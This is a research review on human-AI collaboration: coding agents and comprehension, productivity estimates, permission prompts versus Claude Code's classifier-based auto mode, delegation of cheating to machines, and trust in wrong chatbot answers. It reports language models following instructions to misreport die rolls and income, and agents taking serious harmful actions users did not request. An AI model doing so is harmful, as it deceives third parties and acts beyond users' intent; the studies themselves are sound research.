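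A task counted as complete only if the code passed hidden tests, and participants could keep trying. Wrong suggestions therefore slowed them down, and the study doesn't show how many errors they would have missed without those tests.

### A copilot against an agent

Chen and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot with the agent OpenHands in 2025. Their 20 participants were students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task: analysing data from the web, adding a feature to existing software or fixing a bug. The researchers chose problems that agents had failed to solve on their own.

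Participants got 25% of tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = .02). Judging by the standard errors, there were about 20 attempts with each tool, so roughly 5 were correct with Copilot and 12 with the agent. Participants spent an average of 25.1 minutes on each correct solution with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent.

That halving of effort depends partly on how the researchers measured it. With Copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish. With OpenHands, they counted only the time between the agent stopping and its first action after the next instruction, so they counted time a student spent watching the agent work as no effort. With the agent's working time included, the OpenHands average was 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. The agent did take over some tedious work, such as installing the software a project needed, which took one Copilot user about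 eight minutes.

Some students had trouble following what the agent had done. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another was surprised to receive ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Just over half (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better, though the overall difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = .07). The students rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer, but many would still rather use Copilot.

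Students could choose from several models in Copilot's chat, while OpenHands always ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the agent's advantage may not come entirely from its design. People who used agents every day might also have found the changes easier to follow.

### Understanding your own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe and tested their understanding directly. Half had an agent that edited their files and showed a diff. The others had a chatbot that was much more restricted than an ordinary one. It could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

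The agent's users built a more accurate game and did it faster, but they then did worse on questions about their own code, which they had to answer without looking at it. Some questions tested whether they could recall which functions the code contained, and others whether they knew what a given part was for. The gap was large by the usual standards and appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in those about how the page would behave if a piece of code changed. Predicting this is probably more useful for catching errors than remembering a function's name, so the overall score may exaggerate what the agent's users had lost.

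In the last task, everyone had to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, probably because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, those who had used the chatbot from the start did better. But the earlier tool had affected that accuracy, and a chatbot user who matched the agent's users on the first task may have been an unusually good programmer.

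How students reviewed the agent's changes seemed to affect their scores. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by typing the next request. The seven also knew more to begin with, and their average was still below the chatbot group's. Several students said they saw no need to read the changes because they could see the page working. The agent's users recognised in their own ratings that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent.

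### Learning while coding

Failing to learn a skill needed for the next program is a bigger problem than failing to understand the current one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

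The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The researchers report the gap as 17%, but it is closer to 15% of the available points. It was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when an AI writes the code. The developers without AI may have done better on those questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

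The results varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, but the pattern resembles the one at Middlebury College, where students who used ChatGPT for explanations kept their gains.

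Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat does, because people using agents spend less time thinking about what to ask. This remains a prediction, because their experiment did not include an agent and the web-page study tested knowledge of one program rather than of a new skill.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers more people but is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This association was absent among people who had been on teams for the most prestigious contests. One explanation is that these contests, which ban AI, select people who use it to support practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage logs show people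 using skills they already have, while experiments can measure new skills only on a small scale.

### Feeling faster

Programmers seem to be worse at judging how much time AI saves them than at judging how well they understand their code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how well programmers judge the time saved. They did the study for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly chose Cursor, an editor with a chat panel and an agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

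| Estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

Tasks the developers expected to take longer usually did, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI changed the time their tasks took, even after weeks of using it. Screen recordings showed them writing less code and instead spending time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

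The programmers did check what the AI produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For people who know a large project well, checking and correcting an AI's change may take longer than writing the change themselves. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

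The last two rows of the table come from METR's (2026) update on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on conversations with developers, METR thinks AI was probably saving them more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but the experiment provides only very weak evidence of how much.

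Self-reports give much higher numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, they gave lower median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People may spend the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before, such as building unnecessary dashboards. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

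METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates the savings from records of people's work instead of asking them. Seven staff members completed tasks an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit because they cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent.

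### Approving and interrupting

Usage logs can show how people's habits change over hundreds of sessions with an agent, which short experiments can't, but they record only what people clicked and not what they read. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study by Anthropic based on such logs. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% by about 750 sessions, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

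The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. It may also be partly because people who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

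In August 2026, Anthropic changed that default for most individual and team plans. In the new "auto mode", an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that people were no longer really reviewing the prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

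Even a perfect reviewer would approve most commands, because most are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those that testers refused, so requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the total only to 943.

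The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and its article doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Still, the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so even people who refused three times as many would have approved most of them.

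Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

### Reading lines or checking results

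Programmers who stop reading every line may be neglecting their job, or they may be focusing their attention where it is more useful. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which fits the second explanation. A plan is short, and rejecting it can prevent hours of work in the wrong direction, while users learn very little from the fiftieth request to run a command.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. A session was a "verified success" if a language model judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the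 time and people in other occupations 29%. Across all kinds of session, people who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those at intermediate level or above.

These figures support the idea that a person can direct an agent well without reading its code, as long as they know what the result should be. However, the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make the user look less expert. Code that passes its tests can also still fail in ways the tests don't check.

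In other logs, people seemed to check finished work less, even when they had specified it carefully. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude. Users who got a finished product, such as an app or a document, were 14.7 percentage points more likely than other users to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the AI's reasoning. The differences in checking are small, and people may have tested the app outside the logged conversation.

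Testing code is a good substitute for reading it only if someone other than the agent decides what counts as passing. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions in code editors, describes developers who reported problems with little more than "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. They also asked it what the code did and whether it was correct, so its mistakes had no independent check.

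Suppose an agent misunderstands the request in 10 of every 100 tasks and writes a faulty program each time. If someone who understood the request writes tests that catch 80% of these programs, two pass. If the agent writes the tests and repeats its misunderstanding in half of the ten cases, those five programs pass. The tests catch four of the other five, so six pass in total.

Programmers can also miss faults when they check a program by trying it out. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices built an enrolment app, some with unrestricted help from AI. The researchers then removed the code that made the app wait for a response and the code that undid a failed enrolment. The app still seemed to work under ideal conditions. The novices who had unrestricted help looked for the fault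 in the buttons and other visible parts, and paid little attention to the code that fetched the data.

A test that deliberately made an enrolment fail could have exposed the missing safeguard without anyone reading the code, but someone would have had to think of that test. This is a reason to keep reading code that handles failures, payments or deletions, where ordinary use reveals few problems and a mistake can do serious damage. Anthropic has evidence in favour of auto mode, but still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

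## Delegating by rule, by example and by goal

Programmers who direct an agent mostly decide what they want and leave the method to the agent. This is convenient, but some goals are easiest to reach dishonestly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, give the example of a rental-pricing program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", which they say engaged in unlawful price fixing. A landlord could use such a program without proposing to fix prices. The researchers tested whether people ask for more cheating when they can give a machine a goal and leave the method to it.

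### Ten rolls of a die

The researchers used a standard task for measuring dishonesty. Participants watch a die roll on a screen, report the number and earn one US cent for each point they report. In these experiments everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting them honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Lying carried no penalty, and because the researchers knew the real rolls, they could tell who had cheated.

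In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of these four groups:

- The first group reported their own rolls.
- The second wrote a rule for each of the six numbers, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2".
- The third trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the last they were always six.
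- The fourth set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The machines were short programs, not language models. The program behind the dial changed numbers at random until they added up to the total for the chosen setting.

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups report for themselves instead. About half did, and the results below cover those who used the machine.

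| How people reported | Honest in both experiments | Interval, machine compulsory | Interval, machine optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that many people pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets them ask for money and leave the rest to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone to minimise your tax bill and looking the other way, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

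### Is it the vagueness?

The researchers predicted before collecting data that people would be less honest with the examples and the dial. Because the first experiment assigned people at random, its results can't be explained by dishonest people preferring the dial. Other results fit the explanation less well. A rule leaves nothing vague, yet people who wrote rules were 20 points less honest than people who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. The training examples were not very vague either, since people in a separate check mostly predicted correctly what a machine trained on each set would do. The researchers had also predicted that more people would choose to use the machine when they could instruct it vaguely, but about half chose it whichever interface they had.

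The interfaces also differ in how many lies they require. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so people who reported for themselves had to enter eight false numbers to earn the full 60 cents. People writing rules had to enter five, and people using the examples or the dial made a single choice.

The scoring also favoured some groups. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been scored as honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% in the table. Picking a set of examples at random would give 33%, while hardly anyone would write six honest rules by accident. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the scoring can't fully explain them. But anyone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy, for an extra four cents or so, counted as a partial cheat.

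In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original study, make the similar criticism that the interfaces differ too much to reveal the psychological mechanism. They gave 788 people the same kind of dial and separately varied the labels at its ends and whether people could see what each setting did.

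Half of the participants could try out any setting and see which numbers the machine would report. This preview had no detectable effect on honesty. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (ten sixes), the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it. Participants did use the preview, looking at an average of 7.5 settings, compared with 2.8 without it, and they were better at predicting what they would earn. If people cheat with a dial because they can avoid knowing what it will do, the preview should have made them more honest.

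Changing the labels on the dial did affect people's choices. When the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", 30% of people chose the fully honest setting and 20% chose the most dishonest one, compared with 11% and 31% when it ran from accuracy to profit.

People therefore seem willing to delegate dishonesty even when they know what the machine will do, as long as it has an acceptable name. Engelmann and colleagues point out that there is nothing obviously wrong with maximising profit in a paid online experiment, and their participants rated the high settings as more permissible under that label. Some of them may have thought the researchers were offering a legitimate choice, in which case the dial measured misunderstanding as well as dishonesty. However, even with the word "cheating" on the dial, 70% of people moved it away from full honesty, so the label alone is unlikely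 to explain why people were so much more honest when they wrote rules.

A further experiment could show two groups the same preview, then have one group choose a setting and the other type in the numbers from the preview. Both groups would know equally well what the machine was going to report, so if the second group cheated less, the cause would be having to type the false numbers.

### Instructions in ordinary language

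Most people now instruct AI in ordinary sentences. In the third study, 390 people each reported ten rolls themselves and wrote instructions for two agents, a person and a language model. They later stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report. By that measure, 25% of the instructions were meant to produce some cheating, about the same as with written rules and far below the roughly 85% with the dial.

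This does not fit well with the idea that vagueness is what matters, because people can be as vague as they like in a text box. One difference is that the dial supplies the phrase "maximize profit", while people writing their own instructions have to think of an indirect way to ask for a lie. Some may also have been reluctant to admit what they had wanted. Independent raters classed 40% of the instructions as asking for cheating, which is still less than half the rate with the dial.

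People were not significantly more likely to ask the language model to cheat than to ask the person, but the human and machine agents differed in how they carried out the instructions. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, without revealing whether the writer had meant them for a human or a machine. Human agents earned five cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted. An agent who reported honestly when asked for ten sixes would match only two of them, and so earn 10 cents instead of 50.

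GPT-4 nearly always carried out requests for full cheating, while many people reported honestly and accepted the lower pay. In a later test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% across this task and a similar one about tax.

An agent could also fail to cheat because it missed a hint. That probably doesn't explain the gap, since the results were similar when GPT-4 or human raters classified the instructions by their wording.

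The same requests can therefore lead to much more cheating when a model carries them out. Of the 390 instructions written for a machine, 55 asked for full cheating. Human agents who complied 40% of the time would carry out 22 of them, while a model that complied 98% of the time would carry out 54.

### Telling the model not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues then added one of three sentences to see whether the models would stop. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm "violate principles of fairness and integrity". The second was a more specific statement that reporting the die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty. The strictest was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed the sentence either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or at the end of the user's message.

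GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever sentence was used and wherever it was placed. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's message. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these compliance rates may not hold for current ones. But GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to restrain, so newer models don't necessarily comply better.

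Rahwan calls the most effective safeguard impractical, because someone who wants to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it. The software could add the sentence instead, as the researchers did in their tests. The harder problem is that the sentence has to name the particular kind of cheating. The maker of a tax program can forbid misreporting income because it knows users will be reporting income, but the maker of a general chatbot would have to anticipate every task in which someone might lie.

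### Money that goes to the Red Cross

The fourth study used a tax game with a more obvious victim, because critics could object that taking an extra 25 cents from a research budget is barely dishonest. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. They again instructed both a human agent and a language model in their own words.

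On average, people wanted the model to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%. This difference was statistically significant but small, and raters who read the instructions could not detect it. Without added safeguards, the models carried out about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of requests for full cheating in the die task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models were more cautious because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. The strict prohibition at the end of the user's message was again the most effective safeguard.

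The tax game was harder to understand. The researchers recruited 993 participants but excluded 41 probable bots and 257 people whose instructions to the agent made no sense as a way of reporting income, often because they asked it to work out the tax. The remaining 695 may have been more careful than typical users of tax software.

The study also didn't include the dial, so the most dramatic result, the fall in honesty from 95% to 15%, comes only from the die task. Other research has found that behaviour in that task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, but it mostly studied people who reported their own rolls. Someone who turns a dial towards "maximize profit" for 25 cents might not do the same on a tax return, where they could gain more but could also be fined.

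The 95% may also be unusually high. The die appeared on the participants' screens, so they knew the researchers could see any lie. People tend to be more honest in this version of the task than when they roll a die in private. If participants had rolled their own dice, more of them might have cheated when reporting for themselves, which would have narrowed the gap.

### Handing over the responsibility

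People may delegate moral decisions even when they have nothing to gain. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people across two experiments a choice between two real charitable donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, in some groups to an AI and in others to another participant. They delegated significantly more often to an AI than to another participant.

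The economists had told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. People rated its moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real rather than hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjust their opinion of the AI to justify handing over a difficult choice. Some participants may also have sincerely thought that an AI would be good at comparing charities, but that would not explain why their ratings depended on whether they could delegate to it.

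In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to keep or share with someone else. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did, and they gave away significantly less than those who didn't. Participants with more generous dispositions involved ChatGPT more often, which is evidence against the explanation that people who already wanted to keep more were more likely to use it. It fits the idea that participants used ChatGPT to feel better about keeping the money.

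Delegating to a machine can also reduce blame from others. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants chose whether their own performance on a logic task or an agent's would determine a third person's pay. The agent was either human or an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. In their review of earlier work, Hüholt and Szech report that when the result was bad, people who had delegated to the machine were punished less than those who had delegated to a person. They also cite an experiment in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine, so doing so does not always protect a person's reputation.

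Delegation does not always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them less selfish in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation can be profitable in that game because a player who gives too little may lose along with everyone else, whereas cheating was always the profitable choice in the die task.

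The risk of being caught matters too. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants reported results that either a person or a machine might check, with a penalty for cheating. They cheated about equally under both when the rules for checking were clear, but more under the machine when the rules were ambiguous. The information they received was about the chance of punishment, whereas the preview in the dial experiment showed how the machine would carry out a request.

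### Instructions that leave a record

In the interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis proposes logging what people ask AI to do and limiting vague instructions that state only a goal, especially in finance, healthcare and law enforcement. Rahwan warns there that a log containing "maximize my profit" would not reveal whether the user was hinting at fraud. People can also be vague without dishonest intent. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment on instructing an AI agent through written prompts or past choices. Six of the 296 people who finished it wrote prompts that revealed nothing about their preferences.

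A log of explicit rules would be much better evidence of what someone intended, but writing out every rule would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. For a task such as filing taxes, a tool could let users state a goal and then ask them separately about the few points where lying would save them money, such as whether to declare all cash income. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to answer that question falsely. Köbis and colleagues also recommend always letting people do the task themselves. In both the die and tax studies that used written instructions, 74% of participants said they would prefer doing it themselves in future. Those tasks took little effort, though, and people might prefer to delegate a tax return that takes all weekend.

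## Wrong chatbot answers, confidence and saying "I don't know"

The people reporting die rolls knew the honest answer and only had to decide whether to give it. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so if the reply is wrong, they have to spot the error or admit that they don't know. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people spot such errors and coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people give part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep reasoning about it.

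### Puzzles with planted answers

The two researchers, from the Wharton School, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

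In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. 121 had no AI, and the other 238 could use GPT-4o in a chat window if they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 54.4% | 52.8% |
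| Followed its answer after opening the chat | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Final answer correct, all puzzles | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. A chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised average accuracy to about 51%.

*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, a figure that covers only the puzzles on which they opened the chat. Across all puzzles with a planted error, people opened the chat and accepted its wrong answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

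Many of those people would have been wrong anyway, because the planted error was the mistake people tend to make on their own. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of puzzles, and if it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy on the puzzles where they opened it by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). On that assumption, for every 100 puzzles on which people opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it on about 80 and got about 27 fewer puzzles right than they would have without it.

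After the puzzles, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it, so the chatbot seems to have slightly increased existing overconfidence. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave count following a chatbot's wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and getting the puzzle right as offloading. Across their three experiments, people surrendered to 73% of the wrong answers they consulted and offloaded in 20% of cases. In the rest, they rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. However, a final answer doesn't show how much someone thought about it, so a person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing still counts as having surrendered.

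The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people defer to AI in particular. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found some sign that they do. In one of their experiments, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants, who may simply have argued less fluently.

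### Time limits, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the six with it. Some of this drop came from people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. The limit did not make people open the chat more often, and there was no clear evidence that it made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

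A correct chatbot raised accuracy but did not reduce the effect of time pressure, although the paper describes a correct AI as a buffer against it. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when it was correct, far more than people managed alone. But in the pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when it was right.

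In the third experiment, some of the 450 online participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and immediately learned whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers from the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong answers from the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
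| Correct, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people more selective about the chatbot's advice, but when they asked for advice and it was wrong, they still followed it 58% of the time. Accuracy rose at least as much without the chatbot as with it. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people trying harder in general. Some may also have looked up answers elsewhere, although they were told not to, because they were unsupervised and now had money to gain.

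Shaw and Nave always used rewards for accuracy and immediate feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. This matters because an employer can reward accuracy but can rarely mark an answer as soon as someone gives it.

### Feedback without pay

Jones and colleagues varied feedback on its own. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI. About half discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. It was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on it the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

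| Chatbot's first four answers | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The students with feedback learned the correct answer after each discussion. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, although the instructions warned all these students that the adviser might be wrong. Trust in the chatbot seemed to start high and fall after errors, so people who can't see the errors have little reason to become more careful.

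Feedback made students harder to mislead if the chatbot had been wrong earlier, but easier to mislead if it had been right. Still, it was reasonable for students whose chatbot had been right to trust it. They had learned that it answered all of the first four questions correctly, while they got two wrong despite being very sure of their answers, so the chatbot looked like a better guide than their own certainty.

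The other students saw only a one-line message giving the chatbot's answer. This persuaded 17% of them on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Being able to argue for its answer probably made the chatbot more persuasive, but the two groups also received different descriptions of it. The instructions called the one-line message a hint from an "experimental AI assistant", while students in the conversation group were told only that they would talk to an adviser.

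### Film details that the chatbot got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment without feedback and let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got the hardest question wrong, which asked what car a character drives, but they often got the others right. After the first experiment, the researchers used stored replies from Step 3.5 Flash because the live version had sometimes failed to respond.

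The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live replies on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored replies on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
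| Same, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Stored replies shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These results come from different experiments. The drop from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five drops in "I don't know" answers. The accuracy figures combine the unpaid groups in the last three experiments. The confidence figures come from the experiment in which people rated their confidence, where only 17% of answers were "I don't know" even without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a rating encouraged people to guess.

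The fall in accuracy mostly reflects the choice of questions. Two of the 18 stored replies contained something the answer key would accept, a green turtle and a white football kit (with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6% to 11%, depending on how they described the kit. The unpaid groups with AI scored 7% to 11%. If the chatbot had been right every time, the same copying would have brought accuracy close to 100%. The 9% therefore doesn't show how accurate people are with chatbots in general, although it does mean that some people gave up right answers they would have reached alone.

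Fewer "I don't know" answers are not necessarily a bad sign either. People in the unpaid groups faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so they had little reason to say "I don't know" once the chatbot had given them an answer.

The paid groups are a better test, because people in them had reason to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. Payment made people ask the chatbot slightly less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. It also raised accuracy with AI by 5 to 7 points. But even when they stood to lose money, people with AI rarely declined to answer and mostly still gave the chatbot's wrong answers. Based on the published averages, they lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for people without AI.

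In the last experiment, the reply appeared automatically, much as an AI overview does. This reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as replies on request had. A large difference was unlikely, though, because unpaid participants who had to request replies did so on about nine questions in ten.

### When more confidence is justified

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the chatbot's advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on how accurate participants had reason to expect the chatbot to be, and they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong.

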